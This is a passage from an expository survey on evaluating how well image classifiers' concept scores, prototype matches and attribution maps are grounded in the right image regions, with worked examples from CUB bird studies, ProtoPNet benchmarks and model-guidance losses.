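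The patch-based network responded much more to the named part than to a random area. But judging by the figures, blurring an unrelated part also lowered its score by about 0.28, roughly two thirds of the average drop for the named part. That drop varied widely between parts. Blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 for concepts on the head, compared with 0.135 for concepts elsewhere on the bird. This fits the localization results, in which the same network detected most concepts at the head.

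### Blur, fill or repaint

The result of a removal test can depend on how the tester hides the part. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on a best method, and calls blurring and inpainting good candidates. Inpainting uses a generative model to replace the hidden region with plausible content.

Each method can fail for particular concepts. Blurring a wing removes its pattern but leaves a smudge of its color, so a grounded "red wing" score may correctly stay high. Many CUB concepts are colors, which could explain some of the weak responses in the audit. Black fill removes the red but might raise the score for "black wing". It also leaves the part's outline visible, as Badisa and Channappayya (2024) point out in *Inpainting the Gaps*, so it's a poor test of shape concepts.

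Inpainting can remove both color and outline. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) compared ways of filling the gap left by cutting the whole bird out of 1,000 photographs. A classifier was substantially less accurate after inpainting than after blurring or gray fill, suggesting that inpainting removed more evidence of the bird. Medical researchers have used the technique to replace lesions with healthy tissue, according to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025).

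The generative model may also put the removed part back. Badisa and Channappayya rejected two inpainting models for this reason and chose one that filled the gap with background. They removed parts from photographs in PartImageNet and found that the inpainted images were statistically closer to the originals than masked images were. One explanation method outperformed its rivals when they masked the parts, but not when they inpainted them. Anyone who uses inpainting should check a sample of the edited images before trusting the scores.

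### Masked images are unlike the training data

A network has usually never seen a bird with a black rectangle covering its wing, so its score for such an image may reflect the rectangle more than the missing wing. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found large effects of this kind in ordinary image classifiers. When they blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, a convolutional network classified it as a crossword puzzle. Across many images, the network's predictions shifted toward classes such as "maze" and "carton", and changed quickly even when they removed the least important regions first.

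Matched controls partly answer this objection. If masking disturbs the network equally wherever the mask goes, subtracting the control result removes that disturbance. But masking the background may disturb the network less than masking part of the bird, which is another reason to include a control that masks an unrelated part. Even then, two parts never match exactly in size, contrast or distance from the edge of the bird.

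Controls also can't help when masking disturbs the model so much that it hides the effect of removing the evidence. Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that different explanations ranked as most important. For the convolutional network, blacking out random regions changed the prediction about as often as blacking out regions from the network's own explanation. A near-zero difference between the evidence and control drops can therefore mean either that the evidence doesn't matter or that the mask is hiding its effect. If the control drops are large, the tester should try a less disruptive method before concluding that a concept is ungrounded.

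Vision transformers allow a cleaner removal. They process each patch of an image as a separate item, called a token, so a tester can leave out the tokens for the wing without replacing them. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a transformer mostly kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. Convolutional networks became more stable when they were trained on images with half of the patches missing. Training a concept model this way needs care, because if an image keeps the label "red wing" after the wing is removed, the model learns to infer the wing from the rest of the bird.

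A small drop may also mean that the model has two sources of evidence, either of which is enough for a high score. Controls of this kind don't address that possibility. If the score is the higher of a wing signal and a head signal, hiding the wing leaves the score high as long as the head is visible, even though the wing alone would also produce a high score. The tester can check for this by hiding everything except the wing. If the score stays high, the model has at least learned what a red wing looks like, though the concept is still not fully grounded.

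### Rendered birds with removable parts

In computer-drawn images, a part can be removed without leaving a hole to fill. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50 invented bird species, each with a neutral body and its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To delete a beak, the program redraws the scene without it, leaving no blur or outline.

The training set also contains birds with missing parts, so an image of a bird with its beak deleted is not a new kind of input for the network. A bird without a beak may fit several species, and all of them count as equally valid labels during training.

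Hesse and colleagues used the dataset to test explanations of class predictions. They deleted one part at a time, recorded how far the class score fell, and checked whether the explanation ranked the parts in the same order. They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all were weak at this ranking. Many methods found the important areas but did not reliably indicate how important each area was.

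A researcher could test concept scores on the same images by training a CBM with the 26 part designs as concepts, then deleting the parts one by one. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are species, so a model could use the tail to predict the beak, much as CBMs do on CUB. But if the training set includes birds without beaks and labels their beak concepts "absent", it also teaches the model to use the beak itself. Good results would then show that a CBM can learn grounded concepts from such data, but not that one trained on ordinary photographs has. Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that their simple drawings don't reflect all the difficulties of natural images.

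### Replacing an attribute instead of removing it

A tester can also leave the part in place and change its appearance. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) does this with 38,400 synthetic images of CUB species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A grounded model should detect a yellow crown in that image, not a blue one.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images together from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, the method averages the generator's predictions for the two images wherever they are similar, which carries the yellow crown over to the blue jay. It then gradually lets the images diverge and discards the second one. For each pairing of a species and an attribute, an automatic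 check kept the best 50 of 500 images, and people then removed unreliable attributes and pairings. In a manually checked sample, 98.9% of the attributes were correct.

The 112 commonly used CUB concepts include 17 of the substituted attributes. The table shows how often models detected the new attribute and correctly rejected the old one.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Average of the two | Concept accuracy on CUB |
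|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species-level labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% | 96.7% |
| Independent CBM, per-image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% | 85.3% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% | 82.5% |

The CBM with almost perfect concept accuracy on CUB missed the new attribute in most images and still predicted the old one in about half of them. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, a CBM predicted exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay.

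Averaged over the two columns, the CEM does better than guessing, though far worse than people, and the two CBMs are close to guessing. A model that always gave the same answer would average 50%. Bader and colleagues describe every concept model as worse than chance at detecting the new attribute, but looking only at the new attribute underrates models that rarely answer "present", because they do badly on new attributes and well on old ones.

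CLIP and similar models also struggled to choose one attribute from a group, such as all the crown colors. The best model picked the right one in 46.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for random choice. The models chose the old attribute two to three times as often as would be expected by chance.

Synthetic images may differ from photographs in ways that affect the scores. To reduce this risk, Bader and colleagues used only species that an existing bird classifier always recognized in the generated images, but a classifier can recognize a species without detecting its attributes. A useful control would be to generate ordinary blue jays with the same method and check whether the model detects their blue crowns. If it does, the errors on yellow crowns are more likely to come from the substitution than from the image style.

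## Testing networks that compare image parts with prototypes

The tests described so far compare a score with the concept it is named after, but ProtoPNet (Chen and colleagues) has no named concepts. It shows a box on the new photograph, a box on a training photograph and a similarity score, and the user concludes that the two boxed patches look alike. A tester therefore has to check whether the score comes from the boxed pixels and whether the patches match for a reason a person would recognize.

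### How ProtoPNet computes a match

1. A convolutional network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell $z$ holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. A prototype $p$ is a list of the same length. CUB models have ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. The network computes the squared distance between the prototype and each of the 49 cells.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, which is high when the distance is small:
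$$\text{sim}(z,p) = \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \epsilon} .$$
The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero.
4. The highest of the 49 similarities becomes the prototype's score, also called its activation.
5. Each species' total is a weighted sum of the scores. Training starts with a weight of 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and later pushes the −0.5 weights toward zero.

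Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and that one prototype comes from the shoulder of a red-winged blackbird. On a new photograph, three of the cells might give these values:

| Cell | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 0.02 | log(1.02 / 0.0201) = 3.93 |
| Tail | 0.30 | log(1.30 / 0.3001) = 1.47 |
| Reeds | 2.00 | log(3.00 / 2.0001) = 0.41 |

If no other cell is closer, the prototype's score is 3.93, and with a weight of 1 it adds 3.93 to the total for "red-winged blackbird".

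During training, one loss pulls at least one cell of each image toward a prototype of the correct species, and another pushes all cells away from the prototypes of other species. The training procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype has a corresponding picture. The program draws the box by enlarging the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and finding the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of its values.

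On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet correctly identified 76.1% to 80.2% of the birds, depending on the underlying network. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes.

Chen and colleagues argue that these explanations differ from heat maps computed afterward because the network uses the comparisons to classify. This is true of the scores, since the weighted scores add up to the species totals, but the boxes play no part in the computation. The program draws them on the assumption that a cell in the upper left of the grid describes the upper left of the photograph, and nothing in the training enforces this.

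### Changing only the pixels outside the box

A cell near the shoulder can depend on pixels far outside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure how much this matters:

1. For each test photograph, find the prototype with the highest activation and draw its box. (They use the top 10% of map values, which gives a somewhat larger box than ProtoPNet's.)
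2. Search for small pixel changes that lower this activation as much as possible, without touching any pixel inside the box.
3. Run the altered photograph through the network and draw the box again.
4. Compare the two results.

If the activation depended only on the pixels in the box, nothing would change. The benchmark measures three kinds of change. Location change is 1 minus the intersection over union of the old and new boxes. Activation change is the share of the activation that disappears:

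$$\frac{g(x) - g(\bar{x})}{g(x)} ,$$

where $g(x)$ is the activation on the original photograph and $g(\bar{x})$ the activation on the altered one. Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other species that have a higher activation than this one.

For example, suppose a shoulder prototype's activation falls from 4.0 to 1.0. The activation change is (4.0 − 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.75. If the box measures 80 by 80 pixels and moves 40 pixels sideways, the two boxes share a third of their combined area, so the location change is 0.67. If no prototype from another species ranked ahead of it before and twelve do now, the rank change is 12. A user who saw only the original box could not tell that the match depended so heavily on the rest of the picture.

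Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three successors on CUB. ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, and TesNet measures similarity by projecting each cell onto the prototype rather than computing the distance between them. The "repaired" rows show the best version of each model after extra training measures.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Species accuracy, original → altered photographs |
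|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
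| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |

ProtoPNet's strongest activation fell by almost a quarter even though every pixel in the box stayed the same. Like the attack that Raman and colleagues used on CBMs, this test measures a worst case, not the share of the evidence that normally lies outside the box.

Activation changes are hard to compare between models that define similarity differently. ProtoPNet computes similarity with a logarithm that is steep at small distances, so a slight change in a cell can lower the score considerably. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's good results come mainly from its similarity function, since removing the training losses specific to TesNet hardly changed the results. Drops in species accuracy are easier to compare, and they differ much less between TesNet (5.8 points) and ProtoPNet (8.2 points) than the activation changes do.

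### What the repairs cost

The first repair is an alignment loss. During training, each image passes through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted area set to zero. The loss is the distance between the two similarity maps, $\lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert$, for a randomly chosen prototype of the correct species. The second repair, masking augmentation, covers one to six random rectangles with gray or noise in half of the training images.

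For ProtoPNet on CUB, masking augmentation alone reduced the activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised species accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the alignment loss at its highest weight reduced the activation change further, to 1.7%, but eliminated the gain in accuracy. The second pass also made training take about 40% longer.

For car models, by contrast, masking augmentation alone left ProtoPNet's activation change close to its starting value, at 28.3%, while the alignment loss alone reduced it to 1.7%. It therefore makes sense to try both on the actual task before committing to the longer training. The loss weight also needs some care, because ProtoTree's accuracy on CUB fell from 82.5% to 72.4% when the highest weight was combined with masking.

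ProtoPool's box moved nearly as much after the repairs as before. Sacha and colleagues suggest that its similarity function, which subtracts the average similarity from the highest one, already encouraged concentrated maps and so left the repairs less to improve. This explains the result only in part, because ProtoPool had the worst location change of the four models before the repairs.

### Matches that a person would not make

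Even a prototype that depends only on the pixels in its box may match them for a strange reason. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network gives two patches a high similarity exactly when a person finds them similar. They tested both directions of this condition on CUB.

To find cases where a prototype scored as highly similar to an image part that looked nothing like it, they took correctly classified photographs and searched for faint noise that would make a prototype match a different part of the photograph. The noise could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head first matched the head in the photograph. With the noise added, it matched the bird's stomach even more strongly, although the photograph looked the same to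 a person and the predicted species was still correct.

They then repeated the search on 200 photographs for each of two networks, trying to move each of the five strongest matches. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for the other, though the share of individual matches that moved may have been lower. Noise of the same strength, designed instead to change the predicted species, reduced accuracy to 0%. Such noise can therefore disrupt both the explanations and the predictions, which is a known weakness of neural networks in general.

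The reverse test is more relevant in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs with heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint blocky traces. Similar differences can arise when a dataset combines images from several sources. The researchers then compared each network's accuracy on the original test photographs and on copies compressed in the same way.

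| Underlying network | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The two test sets differ in only half of the species. If accuracy on the other half stayed near 80%, accuracy on the affected species must have fallen to between 10% and 20%. The networks had evidently learned to recognize the species by the compression traces.

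The explanations did not reveal this. On a compressed photograph, the box marked a head, the prototype showed the head of the same species, and the similarity was high. On the original photograph, which looks almost identical, the similarity dropped sharply. Compression also affected prototypes unequally, so the best matches often differed between the two versions. Most people can tell when a match between bird parts makes no sense. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where a user may rely on the explanation to learn which patterns matter.

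Both weaknesses have partial remedies. Training on adversarial noise reduced the success rate of the first test to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. The remedy for compression reduced accuracy much less. Compressing a random half of the images in every training batch, whatever the species, gave an accuracy of 76.3% to 77.7% on the original photographs and only one or two points lower on compressed ones. The similarities also became more stable, though not fully so. This remedy works only if the builder already suspects compression, and it would not help with a difference between cameras that nobody has noticed.

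### Consistency and stability

A prototype's picture comes from a single training photograph. If it shows a head, a user will expect the prototype to match heads in other photographs too. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, test this with CUB's 15 marked body parts:

1. For each test photograph of the prototype's species, center a window of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak of the enlarged similarity map.
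2. Note which marked parts lie inside the window.
3. For each part, compute the share of photographs in which it was inside.
4. Call the prototype consistent if this share is at least 80% for some part.

The consistency score is the share of prototypes that are consistent. If a species has 30 test photographs and a prototype's window contains the crown in 27 of them, the prototype counts as consistent, with a share of 90%. But if the window contains the wing in ten photographs, the belly in nine and a leg in eight, the prototype fails because its most frequent part appears in only 33%.

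The stability score is the average share of photographs in which the window contains exactly the same parts before and after the addition of random noise. These are the results with ResNet-34 as the underlying network:

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
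| Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have movable pieces | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang, Xue and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Across five underlying networks, between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. A user who sees a picture of a head therefore usually can't rely on it to predict what the prototype will match in another image.

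Head prototypes pass the consistency test more easily than others. The crown, forehead, eyes, beak and throat lie close together, so a peak that moves around the head can still keep one of them in the window most of the time. A wing prototype has fewer marked points nearby, and it fails whenever the wing is out of view. The stability score is strict about small movements, since a shift of a few pixels counts as a failure if it pushes one marked point out of the window. Neither score measures evidence dependence.

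In this table, more accurate models tend to be more consistent, which Huang, Xue and colleagues see as a sign that accuracy and interpretability go together. But in their other results, ProtoTree's accuracy rose to 82.2% with a network pretrained on a large collection of wildlife photographs, while its consistency was only 16.4%. Combining five such models raised accuracy to 87.2%, but consistency was still only 16.8%, so measuring accuracy cannot replace testing consistency.

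One cause of inconsistency is a contradiction in ProtoPNet's training. A prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow should match that wing, but the field sparrow has almost the same wing, and training penalizes the prototype for matching it. The prototype may then come to represent some less obvious difference between the species. Huang, Xue and colleagues' model computes each species' total only from that species' prototypes, which raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%. Adding a loss that ties the last layer to an early one, similar to the loss in Huang, Song and colleagues' CBM, raised it another 3.1 points. Three simpler changes, made earlier, had the largest effect. A different similarity function, a loss that makes a species' prototypes differ from one another, and new training settings together raised consistency from ProtoPNet's 15.1% to 52.9%.

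### A broader comparison

Most of these measurements come from researchers who were also proposing their own model. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) instead compares three existing models, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, using 22 measures on four datasets.

PIP-Net uses each channel of its feature grid as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. A softmax pushes each cell of the grid to belong to only one prototype. The network is trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. Prototypes can only count in favor of a class.

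PIP-Net had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, including 74.0% on CUB, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. Its matches also moved least when Schlinge and colleagues changed the brightness and color, added noise and compressed the images, as expected, since its training rewards this kind of stability.

They also counted how many prototypes reach at least a tenth of the highest score in an image. On CUB, the average was 68 for PIP-Net and 1,348 for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's count exaggerates how hard its predictions are to follow, because about 99.3% of the weights in the class predictor are close to zero in both models, which leaves roughly 14 prototypes per species. A person could check 14 matches, although in ProtoPNet some of them count against the species. PIP-Net's count is not always the lowest. On a dataset of ten kinds of animal, it was 71 per image, compared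 with about three for ProtoPool.

All three models did badly on consistency, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. Their prototypes tended to cover several body parts, even when the match in a single photograph looked sensible. ProtoPNet's standard procedure for removing background prototypes barely helped. It did not reliably remove them, and it lowered accuracy on CUB by about one point.

On the birds and cars, the versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool in this comparison were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than first published, and PIP-Net was about 8 points less accurate. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to shorter prototype vectors in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and to a coarser grid (7 by 7 cells instead of 28 by 28) in PIP-Net. A coarse grid makes it harder to isolate a small part, so the original PIP-Net may have better consistency.

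### Can people use the explanations?

Researchers have also tested the explanations on people. Kim, Meister and colleagues published HIVE, a framework for such studies, in 2022. Schlinge and colleagues cite HIVE and another study for the finding that confirmation bias and differing interpretations make it hard for people to guess a model's prediction correctly. They conclude that these models are not yet reliable enough to support human decisions. Huang, Xue and colleagues object that HIVE takes a lot of human labor and produces subjective results. That is a good reason to run automatic tests during development, but no automatic score can show that a person understands a prototype.

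People can also help to repair prototypes. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, present YoursProtoP, a method for splitting a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two things, such as heads and wings:

1. The program looks for prototypes whose strongest patches form separate groups in feature space.
2. A user looks at the patches of one such prototype and sorts them into concept A, concept B or something else.
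3. The program copies the prototype, along with its weights in the class predictor.
4. It trains the original on the patches for A and the copy on those for B, and lowers the response of both to patches from other prototypes. The rest of the network stays fixed.
5. It briefly retrains the class weights of the two new prototypes.

In a study with 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets, each person judged ten prototypes that the program had picked as the most mixed.

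| | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that participants judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Splits that participants judged an improvement | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on how to sort the patches | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Average time | 6 min | 10 min | 8 min |

The first row shows that the program finds prototypes that people also consider mixed. It can't be used to estimate how common mixed prototypes are, since the program chose the worst ones. The second row may make the splits look somewhat better than they are, because participants judged the result of their own sorting and had no other split to compare it with. On the pet photographs, they often disagreed about what the two concepts were. Michalski and colleagues think that many of those prototypes contained more than two concepts, which the method can't separate in one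 round.

On CUB, they also measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten strongest patches that contain its most frequent body part. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for the ten split prototypes, while species accuracy stayed at 84.3%. A program sorted the patches in this test, so the gain does not depend on human labels. But ten patches are a small sample of what a prototype matches. Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net's consistency over the whole test set was notably lower than its published purity.

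Ten splits are few for a network with hundreds of prototypes, but using more may lower accuracy, as it did on the drawn FunnyBirds images.

### Prototypes with named concepts

Splitting makes prototypes easier to recognize but still leaves the naming to the user. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine prototypes with the named concepts of a CBM. Their model needs concept labels for training and classifies an image as follows:

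1. A segmentation network cuts the image into a fixed number of parts and masks everything else.
2. An encoder turns each part into a vector and compares it with the prototypes. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities $q_j$ that the part belongs to prototype $j$.
3. Each prototype has a probability $\pi_{j,c}$ for every concept $c$. The model computes the concept's probability for the part as $\sum_j q_j\,\pi_{j,c}$ and rounds it to 0 or 1.
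4. A class predictor receives only these zeros and ones.

Suppose a wing matches a red-wing prototype with probability 0.9 and a brown-wing prototype with probability 0.1. If the prototypes' values for "red" are 0.95 and 0.05, the model computes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which it rounds to "red".

The user can inspect a table with one row per prototype, showing its picture and its concepts. If a row has a picture of reeds and the concept "red wing", the user can see the fault without a heat map. To keep the pictures realistic, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest part of a training image halfway through training. The model also recomputes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain anything absent from the picture.

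The table also gives users more ways to correct the model. They can relabel a prototype, delete it or add a new one, and the change applies to every later image. Correcting a concept in an ordinary CBM fixes one score in one image, but here it can also rule out all the prototypes that contradict the correction, which may fix other concepts at the same time. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of current CBMs.

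Masking deals with the problem Sacha and colleagues measured, because pixels outside a part can't affect the encoder's vector for that part. They can still affect where the segmentation network draws the outline, and the outline alone may reveal something about the species. Masking doesn't fix the problem Hoffmann and colleagues found. The table defines "red" by resemblance to certain pictures, but the encoder determines what counts as resemblance and could respond to compression traces in those pictures. A user should therefore look at the parts of new images that each prototype matches, as well as the prototype's own picture.

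Masking also guarantees less when the model divides the image more coarsely. The number of parts is a setting, and the design allows a single part that covers the whole photograph. On CUB, using a single part would mask nothing. Each prototype would be a picture of an entire bird with a full list of attributes, and "red wing" would mean only that the new bird resembles one of several birds labeled as having red wings. With species-level labels, the table of prototypes and their attributes could work as a species lookup.

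## Guiding class explanations with boxes and masks

A test can reveal that a classifier recognizes red-winged blackbirds by their reeds, but it doesn't repair the classifier. Model guidance tries to prevent the problem during training. Someone marks the relevant part of each training image, and an extra loss penalizes explanations that fall elsewhere. The simplest version guides the attribution map of a class, such as "red-winged blackbird", and needs only a box around the whole bird:

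$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ compares the map with the marked region, and $\lambda$ controls how much that comparison counts. The attribution method must be differentiable because training uses the gradient of the map with respect to the network's weights. Once trained, the network can classify new images without boxes.

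### Right for the right reasons

The idea became known through Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They penalized input gradients, which measure how much a network's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For each training image, a mask $A$ has the value 1 at pixels that should not matter. With $\hat{y}_k$ as the predicted probability of class $k$, the penalty is

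$$\lambda_1 \sum_d \Big( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \Big)^2 .$$

Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients at irrelevant pixels but do not constrain those at relevant pixels. When a network is confident, small changes hardly affect its output, so even relevant pixels can have small gradients, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. This was an easy case, since the square never overlapped the digit and its position was known exactly.

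### Four losses on four pixels

Later methods use the same idea with other attribution maps and losses. Rao and colleagues compare four of them. $M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $\hat{A}$ is the map divided by its largest absolute value, and $\hat{A}^+$ is its positive part, scaled to a maximum of 1.

In an example image of four pixels, the first two are inside the box, so the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0. The attributions are 1.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.0.

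| Loss | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Average of $\lvert M - \hat{A}^+ \rvert$ over all pixels | (0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 | 0.30 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Average of $-\log \hat{A}^+$ inside the box | (0 + 1.61) / 2 | 0.80 |
| RRR*, adapted from Ross and colleagues | Sum of $\hat{A}^2$ outside the box | 0.4² | 0.16 |
| Energy | Minus the share of positive attribution inside the box | −1.2 / 1.6 | −0.75 |

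The Energy loss is the energy-based pointing game score with a minus sign. Lower values are better for all four losses, but they reach their lowest values on different maps:

| Map | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 1.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.75 |
| Mostly one pixel in the box: 1.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0 | −1 |
| The whole box: 1.0, 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
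| The whole image: 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | −0.50 |

The L1 and cross-entropy losses reward an attribution map for filling the box. A box around a bird also contains sky and reeds, so these losses push the network to use that background as evidence. Cross-entropy doesn't penalize attribution outside the box, and a map that covers the whole photograph gets a perfect score. RRR* and Energy only require the evidence to lie inside the box, so a map concentrated on the bird's red shoulder satisfies both.

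The losses also treat negative attributions differently. RRR* squares them, so it penalizes background that counts against a class. The other three use only positive attributions, so they don't penalize such background.

### Comparing networks, layers and losses

Rao and colleagues tested these losses on VOC and COCO, two datasets of everyday scenes where one photograph can contain several kinds of object. They used three versions of ResNet-50: a standard one, an X-DNN (a variant that makes Integrated Gradients fast to compute), and a B-cos network, whose design gives the exact contribution of each pixel to a class score. They started from models pretrained on ImageNet and applied the guidance during fine-tuning. They guided the maps at the input, at the final layer or in between. To save time, they guided only one randomly chosen class per image.

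Guidance has two goals, so there is no single best model: one setting may localize better while another classifies better. For each combination of network, layer and loss, Rao and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and evaluated every saved version of the model on F1, pointing-game energy and IoU. They kept only the Pareto front, which is the set of versions for which no other version was at least as good on all three metrics and better on at least one. Comparing whole fronts makes the comparison less dependent on one lucky choice of $\lambda$.

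The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between energy and F1, and L1 gave the best IoU. These results are partly due to the design of the losses, since each resembles the measure on which it did best. A fairer comparison used VOC images with exact object outlines. Within the boxes, models trained with the Energy loss put more of their attribution on the object itself than models trained with L1.

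The models with the best localization at the input layer on VOC were:

| Network | Positive attribution inside the boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| X-DNN | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| Standard | 55.8% | 69.0% |

The networks also differ in attribution method, so the first column doesn't show how much more the B-cos network relies on objects. The F1 scores are easier to interpret, and the standard network and the X-DNN lost much more accuracy than the B-cos network in reaching their best localization. At the final layer, guidance improved localization for all three.

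Guidance works with few boxes. With boxes for 1% of the VOC training set, or 25 images, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. The boxes can also be imprecise if the loss doesn't reward filling them with attribution. Enlarging them by up to 50% made almost no difference to models trained with the Energy loss, but clearly worsened those trained with L1. These annotation tests used B-cos networks with guidance at the input, so other networks may need more boxes.

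### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water, used to test whether a classifier relies on the background. In the version that Rao and colleagues used, every landbird in the training and validation sets appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, both kinds are equally likely to appear on land or water. Rao and colleagues gave the model boxes for a random 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs.

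| Training of the B-cos network | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |

Waterbirds on land are the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Guidance improved accuracy on this group by 12.7 points, but the model still misclassified 44% of these birds, so it evidently used the background a good deal.

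In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network to classify the background instead and marked the area outside the box as relevant. The Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same boxes can therefore steer a network toward the bird or away from it, which suggests that guidance does more than make training more stable.

### Does only the map change?

The main objection to guidance is that it trains the explanation directly, so a network could learn to produce a better map while still using the background. The map would then conceal this problem.

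This is possible in principle. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. For example, if reeds raise the "blackbird" score by 3 and don't affect the "sparrow" score, subtracting 3 from both scores whenever reeds are present leaves the probabilities unchanged. The blackbird score then no longer depends on reeds, so they disappear from its map. The sparrow score now falls when reeds are present, but the Energy loss ignores this negative attribution.

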